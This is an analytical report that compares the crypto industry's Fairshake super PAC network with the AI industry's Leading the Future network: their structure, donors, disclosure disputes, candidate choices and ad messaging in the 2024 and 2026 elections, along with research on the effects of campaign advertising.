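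Leading the Future deliberately copied Fairshake. It hoped to repeat the crypto network's success, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported at the launch in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). Citation Needed describes it as explicitly modelled on Fairshake. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) takes a similar view and places both networks in a longer history of industry spending that includes oil and pharmaceutical companies.

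| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead committee registered | March 2023 | August 2025 |
| Republican affiliate | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Democratic affiliate | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Later additions | None in the 2024 cycle | American Mission Florida (state races), Building the Future (data centres) |
| Committees that buy ads | Lead committee and affiliates | Affiliates only |
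| Josh Vlasto | Spokesman and media strategist | Co-leader, treasurer of Think Big |
| Zac Moffatt | No known role | Co-leader |
| Chris Lehane | Helped to launch it | Took part in talks before the launch |
| Largest donors | Coinbase and Ripple, from company money; Andreessen and Horowitz | Andreessen and Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Share from the four largest | About 83% (2024 cycle) | About 99% |
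| Cash at the end of 2025 | $193.0 million | $49.6 million |
| Nonprofit arm | Cedar Innovation Foundation, which denies a formal link | Build American AI, openly affiliated |

Leading the Future's committees and early transfers match Fairshake's almost exactly. Fairshake sent its two affiliates nearly equal sums in the first half of 2024. Leading the Future gave each of its two affiliates $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter. Equal payments let the network tell both parties that it favoured neither.

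Unlike Fairshake, Leading the Future's lead committee leaves all federal election advertising to its affiliates. Transformer's campaign finance tracker page, *Leading the Future* (2026), lists no independent expenditures by the committee as of early June. Fairshake attacked Katie Porter in its own name, whereas Leading the Future's attack ads against Democrats carry the name of Think Big, a committee whose stated mission is to back Democrats who favour AI.

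The lead committee also funds state races. In March 2026 it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds for governor. State politics matters more to AI companies than it did to Fairshake's donors, whose main dispute was with a federal agency. The AI network mainly wants Congress to override state AI laws. Congress refused twice in 2025, and until it agrees, the network's next best option is to support sympathetic governors.

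### The people

Josh Vlasto, who speaks for Fairshake and runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, is the most visible link between the two networks. Moffatt is a Republican who was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for the Republican National Committee. Vlasto comes from Democratic politics, so the two leaders cover both parties, as the two affiliates do. At the start of 2026, the two networks he represented had a combined $243 million in the bank, though different donors controlled most of each network's money.

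Andreessen and Horowitz are the other direct link between the networks. Their firm gave about $24 million to Fairshake in 2025, and the two men gave $25 million to Leading the Future. They were the only large donors to both, and presumably knew from funding Fairshake how such a network works.

Chris Lehane's role is less clear. Press accounts credit him with helping to launch Fairshake. By 2025 he was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and before Leading the Future launched, he held talks with Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. He also advised Brockman on political giving.

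OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* describes the Brockmans' support as personal and states that the company neither directs the network nor has "visibility into their operations". Both accounts could be accurate, because an executive can help start a network without the company running it afterwards. But the statement does not address how the network began, so it leaves Lehane's early role unexplained.

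### Company money and personal money

Coinbase and Ripple gave company money to Fairshake while both were fighting the SEC. Leading the Future's donors include no large AI developer, and its only gift from an AI company is $100,000 from Perplexity.

This gives the donors' companies some distance, though not much. OpenAI can say that its president's politics are his own, which Coinbase couldn't have said about a transfer from its corporate account. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the network as funded by OpenAI's president and its investors, and most readers of such coverage will have concluded that OpenAI was behind it.

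Personal giving is probably also less dependable than corporate giving, because a company with a case in court has a reason to keep paying until the case ends. Brockman's political interests extended beyond one network. In September 2025, the same month he and his wife gave to Leading the Future, they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump.

The AI network also had no close equivalent of Stand With Crypto. Coinbase could present its customers as a constituency because they owned an asset and wanted its price to rise. People who use a chatbot have no such stake in the company that makes it. The closest thing to a scorecard came from Innovation Council Action, a separate nonprofit that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and crypto, supports. According to Axios, it planned to grade lawmakers on their backing for Trump's AI agenda. The crypto industry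 split in a similar way when some of Fairshake's earlier donors moved to a committee that openly supported Trump.

### A smaller reserve and a richer opponent

Fairshake entered 2026 with almost four times as much cash in its super PACs as Leading the Future. Even if the AI network's claim of $70 million was correct, the ratio was nearly three to one. It might be fairer to compare Leading the Future with Fairshake at the same point in Fairshake's first campaign. In December 2023, Fairshake announced that its three committees had raised $78 million, so Leading the Future was behind but on a similar scale.

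The AI network also had to expect opposition, whereas no organised group with comparable money had fought Fairshake in 2024. Within months of Leading the Future's launch, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, a network that supports stricter AI rules. It has the same structure, with a bipartisan super PAC, a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit called Public First Action. The AI developer Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million.

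Public First's super PACs never held much money at once, and had about $2.1 million between them at the end of June. The nonprofit held larger sums. According to Carson, it had more than $50 million in April, and it sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in the second quarter. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. Outsiders can't tell whose donations funded the $10 million. Leading the Future's super PACs were more transparent in this respect, because their donors gave directly and in their own names.

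### Build American AI

Build American AI, led by Nathan Leamer, is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs the network's issue campaigns. The lead committee's first two reports list only one payment to it, the $500,000 in October 2025. If the nonprofit did hold about $20 million at the end of that year, nearly all of the money came from donors the public can't identify. They may be the same four people who gave openly to the super PAC, though those four have no obvious reason to hide, or they may include companies that didn't want to be publicly linked to the network.

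Leamer has argued that messages about AI reviving American manufacturing, or giving consumers useful tools, will persuade voters more than arguments about regulation. The group has put this into practice partly through social media. In May 2026, Wired reported that the group was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and portray Chinese AI as a threat.

A month later the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, connected Build American AI to several fake accounts. One, called "JonathanDoomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted pro-China messages and memes that promoted violence to stop the technology. Build American AI replied, without denying the connection, that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy". On the crypto side, Cedar's known campaigns were conventional ads, but both groups can keep most of their work private.

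### A committee that appeared in October

Shortly before the general election, the network added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. The new PAC began running ads in mid-October. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows $2.51 million in independent expenditures, all of it for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom American Mission was already supporting.

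The same page shows no receipts as of September 30, and money that arrived after mid-October would appear only in the post-election report. The funds very probably came from the lead committee, which had plenty of money. But a voter who looked the committee up during the campaign would have found its name and address but no donors listed.

Fairshake didn't need such a committee in 2024 because Defend American Jobs could have run any ad for a Republican, and American Mission could have done the same here. The new committee's name may have suited ads about construction jobs better than one associated with AI. Using a separate committee also kept the cost out of American Mission's accounts.

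### The complaint about hidden payments

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but Campaign Legal Center disputes how they report their spending. On May 5, 2026, it asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission for sending almost all their money to two new companies and reporting nothing about where it went next.

By late April, Think Big had spent $6.7 million, 97% of it to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4.4 million, about 94% of it through Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use addresses at mailbox shops in Nevada. Neither has a website. According to the complaint, Lantern has no known clients other than Think Big, and Summit Ridge has none other than American Mission and its Florida namesake. Yet Think Big and American Mission reported paying the two companies for television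 and digital ads, text messages, several kinds of consulting and even banking fees.

The law requires a committee to report the name of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. It does not always have to name the firms that its contractors hire in turn. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC let a committee leave these out when

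- the contractor was separate from the committee and shared no staff with it;
- the two had negotiated their contract at arm's length;
- the contractor was free to work for others and expected to.

Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all three tests. It has good evidence on the third, because companies with no visible way of finding customers are unlikely to expect any. On the first two tests, it infers its conclusions from the dates, the addresses and the range of services. It doesn't know who owns the companies or works there, and Delaware doesn't require them to disclose this.

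The FEC has acted in comparable cases. In one, Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for phone calls through his advertising firm because he didn't want his reports to show a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator for his support through a contractor. But the committees in those cases were hiding a particular payee, and the contractor did none of the work that the payments covered. Nobody outside the network knows whether it wants to hide a payee, or how much of the work the two companies do themselves.

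That difference could decide the case. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must report whom its contractor paid only when the contractor is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center disputes this reading and has challenged the dismissal in court. Under the commissioners' reading, the two companies would probably not count as conduits if they could show that they planned the campaigns and chose the suppliers.

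If a super PAC and a candidate hire the same firm, the firm can carry plans from one to the other, and a list of suppliers is one of the few ways to notice. Such a list would also show whether the network's leaders profit from its spending. Moffatt founded a firm that makes digital ads. There is no evidence that it works for the network, but the reports as filed couldn't show whether it does.

The lead committee's own accounts are more informative and list its lawyers, its pollster and its compliance firm. But in a similar pattern on a smaller scale, about 70% of its running costs in 2025, some $386,000, went to one company in Henderson, Nevada, called Prusik Partners, for combinations of services such as "management consulting / bank fee / subscription / travel". The complaint does not cover these payments.

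By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, so the complaint had not stopped the practice. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions. It may have answered the FEC, which gives the subject of a complaint a chance to reply but keeps the file confidential until it closes the case. The FEC had no quorum during the campaign, so it could not have voted to open an investigation, and the complaint is presumably still in its backlog.

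## How did the two networks choose candidates and write their advertisements?

An industry that wants a law passed usually needs votes from both parties. In spring 2026, all 13 Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee voted to advance the CLARITY Act, the crypto industry's main bill, while the Democrats voted nine to two against it, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Republicans held 53 seats in the full Senate, so they needed seven more votes to reach the required 60. The Senate blocked the bill in September.

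Spending on both sides is also insurance, because friends in one party are much less useful when the other party wins Congress, as the Democrats did in November 2026. It makes threats more believable too, since a committee that only helps Republicans can't threaten to support a Republican's Democratic opponent. Democrats also have no reason to change their votes if they expect the committee to attack them however they vote.

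Fairshake's defenders told Axios that its purpose is to reward allies and punish critics in either party, not to support Republicans automatically. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the network was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

Critics think the balance is mostly for show. White wrote early in 2026 that Fairshake had kept up "a veneer of nonpartisanship", which let the industry claim that it only wanted clear rules and protected it politically if Democrats won. She found that 92% of what crypto companies and executives had given directly to candidates and partisan committees for 2026 had gone to Republicans. That figure is a better measure of the industry than of the network, since it includes donors who had stopped giving to Fairshake or had never been among its main funders.

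### How they found their candidates

Stand With Crypto, the advocacy group that Coinbase created, publishes ratings that identify supporters and critics of crypto. Axios reports that the Fairshake network has used these ratings to decide whom to support or oppose.

Candidates new to politics have no voting record to grade, but they can post their views where a super PAC will see them. Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future supported with about $511,000, had sections on AI and cryptocurrency on her campaign website, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wrote favorably on his site about embracing both technologies and got $1 million in support from crypto committees in a 2025 special election. A committee can read these pages without contacting the candidate, so the practice doesn't break the rule against coordination.

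Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI committees were spending on candidates who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. They also wanted candidates who could win. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that the major networks had not backed a single underdog.

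The two networks often chose the same candidates. Their Republican affiliates, Defend American Jobs and American Mission, both spent in 15 races and supported the same candidate every time, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. They share a strategist and a major donor, so support from both is not much stronger evidence of a candidate's appeal than support from one.

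### Testing the balance

In 2024, Fairshake sent 63% of its transfers to its Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, and 37% to its Democratic one, Protect Progress. The whole imbalance came from one race in Ohio, where Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million. That left it at most about $24 million for all its other races, even assuming it received every direct gift to the affiliates. Protect Progress had at least $31.7 million. The network also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, win competitive Senate races.

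More detailed figures are available for 2026, mostly from Grigera Naón's *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (2026) for Fairshake and from Citation Needed's tracker for Leading the Future.

| $ million, 2026 cycle | Fairshake network | Leading the Future network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting Republicans | 75 | 18.8 (50%) |
| Supporting Democrats | 30 | 10.6 (28%) |
| Opposing Democrats | 36 | 8.2 (22%) |
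| Opposing an independent | 13.5 | 0 |
| Opposing Republicans | Close to 0 | 0 |
| Total | 154.5 | 37.6 |

(The Fairshake figures above the total are rounded, but they add up to the $154.5 million that White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives for the network. That leaves next to nothing for attacks on Republicans.)

Money spent against Democrats did not always help Republicans. Fairshake spent about $24 million against Sherrod Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate from Ohio, which helped a Republican. But it also spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois, where other Democrats stood to gain. The $13.5 million spent against Dan Osborn, an independent in Nebraska, helped the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts.

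If most of the remaining $12 million against Democrats was for primaries, the money that helped each side comes to roughly

$$\text{Republicans: } 75 + 24 + 13.5 = 112.5, \qquad \text{Democrats: } 30 + 12 = 42.$$

This is a 73% to 27% split. Without the $64 million that went into Ohio, it would be $48.5 million to $42 million, so one race again accounts for most of the gap.

Fairshake's support for Republicans extended beyond Ohio, where it was fighting an old critic. The money for Democrats had also changed since 2024. White found that crypto committees now spent it largely in Democratic primaries, where it couldn't cause Republicans to lose a seat. In the general election they gave no Democrat more than about $1 million, and the three who got that much were incumbents in safe or likely seats. Fairshake spent in four competitive general-election races and backed the Republican in all four.

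The critics were right that Fairshake wasn't bipartisan in 2026 if "bipartisan" means neutral about which party controls Congress. It was still bipartisan in the sense of having allies in both parties, and a bill needs those allies' votes.

By the same method, Leading the Future's spending splits evenly between the parties, at $18.8 million each. The Democratic total combines $10.6 million spent for Democrats with $8.2 million spent against one Democrat, Alex Bores, in a primary. A nearly even split isn't surprising, since the lead committee had sent equal sums to its two affiliates, but it is odd that 44% of the Democratic total paid for an attack on a Democrat. The network spent no money against Republicans, so a Republican lawmaker looking at the 2026 record would have seen it support many members of the party and oppose none.

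### Candidates and dollars

How partisan these networks look depends on whether one counts candidates or dollars. Of the seven candidates Leading the Future supported with the most money, five were Democrats and two were Republicans. But the two Republicans got about $6.4 million and the five Democrats about $5.7 million, because $5.2 million went to one Republican, Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina.

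Crypto spending was even more lopsided. Crypto committees spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, an average of $1.7 million, but the median seat drew only $367,000. They spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, a total of around $3.9 million, or 6% of what the industry spent in Ohio.

White counts 105 safe contests and 44 competitive ones among the races where crypto and AI committees spent money. The safe contests were 61% of the races and took 18% of the money, while the competitive ones were 26% of the races and took 72%. A little spending in a safe race can buy goodwill, so the number of candidates reflects part of the strategy, but it is a poor guide to which election results the donors were trying to change.

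### Alex Bores and Chris Gober

By January 2026, Leading the Future had publicly chosen to oppose one candidate, Bores, and support another, Gober. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for an open House seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. He was a sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Gober, a Republican from Austin who had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, was running to succeed Michael McCaul, a retiring Texas congressman.

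Bores had never cast a vote in Congress. The network went after him for what he had done in a state legislature, and state legislatures were the source of the laws that its donors most wanted to override. Other state lawmakers with an AI bill and hopes of higher office could draw the obvious conclusion. The district was also so Democratic that the attack carried no risk of giving the seat to a Republican. (Bores lost the primary in June.)

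By targeting Bores, Leading the Future risked helping him, because he was already running on tech regulation and an attack by AI investors fitted his argument. Katie Porter, Fairshake's first target, couldn't easily build a campaign around her quarrel with the crypto industry, because it was a small part of her public image.

Gober was a much safer choice. American Mission spent about $747,000 on him by late February, more than on any other congressional candidate in Texas, and paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. He won the nomination in a seat that Republicans were likely to hold. By mid-March the network had spent only on Republicans in Texas, although it had said it would support both parties. Its first pick was a former lawyer for Musk's super PAC, which was reassuring to Republicans who doubted where the network's sympathies lay.

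The network began by attacking a Democrat and helping a Republican, which did little to show that it was bipartisan. It partly corrected this in the Illinois primaries in March, where Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, both Democrats.

### Republican complaints

Some Republicans thought the networks were not partisan enough. In October 2025, White House officials complained to NBC News about Leading the Future, and one called it a "slap in the face". President Trump had given the AI industry much of what it wanted, and the officials resented that the committee planned to help Democrats. They also resented that the committee's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, had once worked for Chuck Schumer.

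Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. was almost a quarter of the $102 million that Trump's super PAC raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Brockman made the gift in September, before the complaint, which suggests it was not an apology. Once the public learned of it, around New Year, Democrats had their own reason to distrust the network, and Common Dreams described its principal backers as including top MAGA donors.

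In spring 2026, Republicans were pressing Fairshake, which had $165 million, to say whether it would oppose Brown again. Republican strategists told Axios that they couldn't plan their autumn budgets without knowing, and that airtime would only get more expensive. They suspected the network was either hedging against a Democratic victory or trying not to offend Democrats whose votes it needed. They also disliked that Stand With Crypto had raised its grade for Chris Pappas, a Democrat running for the Senate in New Hampshire, from an F to an A within eight months.

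Brown had softened too. His spokesman said that he recognised cryptocurrency as "a part of America's economy" and would keep an open mind. Fairshake still spent heavily against him. It may have doubted his sincerity or yielded to Republican pressure, but there is no public evidence for either explanation. A threat works best when people who give in can expect to be left alone, and other critics could see that a change of tone had not protected Brown.

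Some crypto donors had already stopped waiting and set up committees for Republicans only:

- Digital Freedom Fund is where the Winklevoss twins and Kraken took their money, more than $21 million from the twins and $1 million from the exchange.
- First Principles Digital has ties to Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming and the industry's most enthusiastic supporter in Congress. It announced a multi-million-dollar campaign for Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican whom Fairshake had passed over in 2024.
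- Fellowship PAC, which Americans for Financial Reform connects with the stablecoin company Tether, claimed at its launch in September 2025 to have more than $100 million committed. Its year-end report showed no money at all. It later received $10 million and spent $500,000 of it on Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas.

These committees were smaller than their announcements suggested. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Rogers got about $810,000 from a committee linked to Lummis. All crypto committees outside the Fairshake network spent roughly $16 million, about a tenth of the industry's total. The Winklevosses and Kraken had given Fairshake only about $6 million in 2024, so it could afford to lose their money, but their departure weakened its claim to speak for the whole industry.

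### Ads about everything else

Voters could rarely have guessed from these networks' ads what the donors wanted. White recounts in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that in Ohio in 2024, Defend American Jobs presented Bernie Moreno as a candidate who would create factory jobs and keep the state's tax money from illegal immigrants. According to DL News, Fairshake's ads against Porter and against Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, were about their ethics and left out their opposition to crypto. The Nation found "zero mention of crypto" in the party affiliates' ads that year, though White had written during the campaign that the ads rarely mentioned crypto, or even technology.

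Leading the Future followed the same practice. American Mission's ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Steinmann's ad promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 300 online video ad campaigns by the investigative group Bellingcat, and concludes that the AI committees' ads often do not mention AI. In Utah, a Think Big ad praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". Much of the money for that ad and for Gober's came from the same four people. The rival Public First network did the same, running separate ads for Democrats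 and Republicans in Texas, so the practice has little to do with which AI rules the donors prefer.

David Nickerson, a political scientist who worked on Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, told reporters that leaving crypto out of the advertisements was "probably a savvy move", because mentioning it could put off voters who distrust it, according to Newsio (2024). White told DL News that most voters don't care about crypto and that many dislike it. A committee that wants a friendly lawmaker only needs that candidate to win, so it can use whatever message works best in the district.

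Think Big's ads against Bores quickly moved from AI regulation, the committee's real subject, to immigration enforcement. An early ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Think Big also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software firm that does work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," a narrator says in an ad quoted by NBC News. Bores says he left Palantir because he objected to that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports Leading the Future. The patchwork of state laws matters to AI companies, but Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were far more likely to be angry about ICE.

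Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the network, was one of a few exceptions. In Kansas, it promoted AI openly and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate the technology for their own benefit.

By autumn 2026, a lack of voter interest could no longer plausibly explain why the AI committees kept quiet about AI. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns and their allies used ads about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its count includes ads about billionaires and tax breaks, so it isn't a count of ads about AI policy. It still suggests that campaigns thought attacking the industry would win votes, while the industry's own committees mostly didn't expect to gain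 any by defending it.

### Posts that left out the payer

Build American AI did talk about AI, partly through the influencers it paid. On April 1, 2026, Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, posted an Instagram video of herself in front of an American flag, saying that AI "lets me focus on what matters most". She called for investment in American-made AI. She labelled the post an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. Wired's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* traced the money to Build American AI.

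The video was part of the first stage of a two-stage campaign. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, accused the AI super PACs of "running sketchy ads without disclosing the source". The criticism fits Strahle's post better than the super PACs' television ads. Her followers knew that the subject was AI but couldn't tell who was paying her, while the television ads have to name the committee that paid. Viewers of Gober's ad could therefore find out who had paid for it, though they would not have known that AI was the reason.

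The nonprofit also spent almost half a million dollars building a list of supporters, mostly through paid ads, and described the result as grassroots activism. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* compares this with Stand With Crypto, which showed how useful such a list can be to an industry. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First, called the list "vaporware". He has reason to belittle it, but people who clicked on an ad are likely to be less committed than crypto owners.

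### Does it matter if voters know who paid?

Federal law requires an ad to name the committee behind it but not the committee's donors, so viewers learn only the name "American Mission". In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an outside group and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those who saw this information were more supportive of the candidate under attack, though the effect seemed to depend on how the researchers presented the information.

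Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler reached a similar result in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015). In their experiment, ads from an unknown group worked better than ads from a candidate, and disclosing the donors reduced that advantage. The two studies suggest that an uninformative name like "Think Big" benefits the people who chose it.

I expect the effect to be smaller in a real campaign, because participants in an experiment get the donor information around the time they see the ad, while most voters never look up a filing. Neither experiment involved crypto or AI money, and the effect probably depends on how people feel about the donor's industry.

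White argues from actual races that voters often reject industry money once they learn about it. Stratton and La Shawn Ford, another Illinois Democrat, told voters about the crypto spending against them and won their primaries. But Stella Pekarsky, who ran against Walkinshaw in Virginia, also made an issue of crypto money and lost. Bores made an issue of AI money and lost too. Four races are too few to separate the effect of the message from the strength of the candidates.

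Opponents can at least tell voters about the donors. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District, and one general election ad attacked her for having the support of an AI super PAC.

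## Did crypto money change results in 2024?

Crypto money probably decided at least one close House primary in 2024, and it may have decided the Senate race in Michigan. But Fairshake owes its reputation mostly to the defeats of Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Katie Porter in California, who would both probably have lost anyway.

The network's record looks impressive. PowerMap (2026), a website about money in politics, puts its win rate in the general election at 91%. By late June 2024 it had come out ahead in 33 of the 35 races it entered, according to a CNBC count cited in Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024). Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, lost after the network spent about $40 million to help his opponent, and Porter lost after it spent about $10 million against her. A good Republican year can't explain the whole record, because Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego,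 the two Democrats the network helped most, won Senate seats in Michigan and Arizona while Donald Trump carried both states.

Some politicians give the industry full credit. "Literally, the [crypto] industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate," Brown's Republican successor as committee chair, Tim Scott, told a crypto conference, as reported by Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, an article for the news site Semafor. (Scott was speaking to the people who had paid for the ads.)

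### What a win rate measures

A network that backs favourites should be judged against how often they would have won anyway. Suppose that candidate $i$ would win with probability $p_i$ without the network's help. If the help makes no difference, the expected win rate across $n$ candidates is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

A win rate is evidence of influence only to the extent that it exceeds this number. Nobody seems to have published the number for Fairshake's full list of candidates, but similar figures exist for Stand With Crypto, which endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, 32 of them incumbents. White found that 82% of the 39 had at least a 75% chance of winning, and 27 had at least a 90% chance.

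That leaves five candidates with chances between 75% and 90%, and seven below 75%. If the typical chances in the three groups were 97%, 83% and 50%, the expected win rate is

$$\frac{27(0.97) + 5(0.83) + 7(0.50)}{39} \approx 87\%.$$

So a list like this would have a win rate in the high eighties without advertising, and slightly more optimistic guesses would raise it to 91%.

However, these endorsements came from a separate organisation, Stand With Crypto, and leave out the races where Fairshake spent the most. Bankless' *Stand With Crypto Delivers 2024 Election Endorsements* reports that the group endorsed nobody in the Ohio, Michigan and Arizona Senate races. The 82% figure is good evidence of how the industry chose candidates to support, but not of whether the $60 million in those three states was well spent.

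Many of the candidates Fairshake supported with small sums were incumbents in safe seats, and voters re-elected 96.6% of incumbents in 2024 (Torres-Spelliscy, *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections*). The races where the network bought a lot of television in the autumn are a fairer test. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025) lists 18 House districts where Fairshake ran broadcast ads after September 1. Fairshake backed the incumbent in all of them, nine Democrats and nine Republicans. Thirteen won and five lost: Mary Peltola in Alaska, Mike Garcia and Michelle Steel in California, Yadira Caraveo in Colorado and Lori Chavez-DeRemer in Oregon.

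That is a win rate of 72%, which shows how much the 91% depends on easy races. It doesn't mean that the ads failed, because Fairshake had picked several members in serious trouble, and some of the 13 winners may have needed the help. The industry as a whole had a similar record where it spent the most. Lang (2024), writing for Reuters, listed the ten races with the most crypto money, including gifts from individual donors. The industry's candidates eventually won seven of them. The three who lost were Steel, Caraveo and John Deaton, who challenged Elizabeth Warren in a race that Fairshake had mostly avoided.

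### How much can advertising move?

The effect of campaign money is hard to measure because donors don't spend at random. They prefer candidates who are likely to win, which makes money look more powerful than it is, but they also rush to help allies in trouble, which makes it look weaker. Researchers get around this by running experiments or comparing places where similar voters happened to see different numbers of ads.

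Kalla and Broockman took the first approach in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 40 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters and not others, mostly by mail, phone or home visits. They added nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation, most of them randomised. In the final two months of a general election, contact had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact persuades 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading was 1 in 175.

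In a randomised experiment, the opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so it can't cancel out the effect by responding to those voters in particular. Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a campaign, most voters have already heard what they care to know and rely on party. Contact many months before the election did change minds, but where researchers checked, the effect had faded by election day.

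They had less evidence about television than about the other methods, which makes it harder to judge Fairshake. The best source on television is *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which covers more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. It compares each county's vote with the difference between the numbers of Democratic and Republican ads on local stations in the last 64 days of the campaign.

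The more careful of its two designs compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania, for example, are both largely rural and gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their votes in 2012. But one is in the Pittsburgh market and the other is in the Johnstown-Altoona market, so their residents can see very different numbers of ads for the same candidate. Sides and colleagues also checked whether future ads appeared to affect earlier elections, which would have meant that something other than the ads was driving the results. They found no such effect.

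| Office | Effect of 100 extra ads, neighbouring counties | Effect of 100 extra ads, all counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President | 0.018 points | 0.027 points |
| Senate | 0.038 points | 0.055 points |
| House | 0.084 points | 0.091 points |
| State treasurer | 0.352 points | 0.337 points |

(The effects are on a candidate's share of the two-party vote.)

Advertising has a larger effect in races for less prominent offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of people could not place the average presidential candidate on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. The ads seem to work by persuading people, since they had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out.

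The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In a Senate race, 100 extra ads in a market move roughly one voter in 2,600. Few experiments could detect an effect that small, but a committee that buys thousands of ads can still gain a useful number of votes.

A later estimate by Ridout and colleagues for the 2024 presidential race is even smaller. They looked at counties in uncontested states where local stations also serve a swing state, so residents saw ads meant for their neighbours. A thousand extra ads for Kamala Harris were associated with a gain of 0.08 points. Ads aired after October 1 had no detectable separate effect.

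Kalla and Broockman did find clear effects in primaries. But Sides and colleagues excluded primary ads, so there is no comparable estimate of how many votes a given number of ads will win in a primary.

No published study seems to have measured the effect of Fairshake's own ads. Such a study should be possible, because commercial trackers record which committee ran each ad and in which market. A researcher could compare Ohio counties that saw many of the network's ads with neighbouring ones that saw few. Until someone does this, the best anyone can do is apply the general estimates to particular races.

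### Ohio

Brown lost to Moreno by 206,434 votes, or 3.6 percentage points, according to Akashic's *Ohio 2024 Senate Election*. Harris lost Ohio by 646,417 votes, or 11.1 points, according to the same site's *Donald Trump carried Ohio R+11.1*. Brown got about 117,000 more votes than Harris, and Moreno got about 323,000 fewer than Trump.

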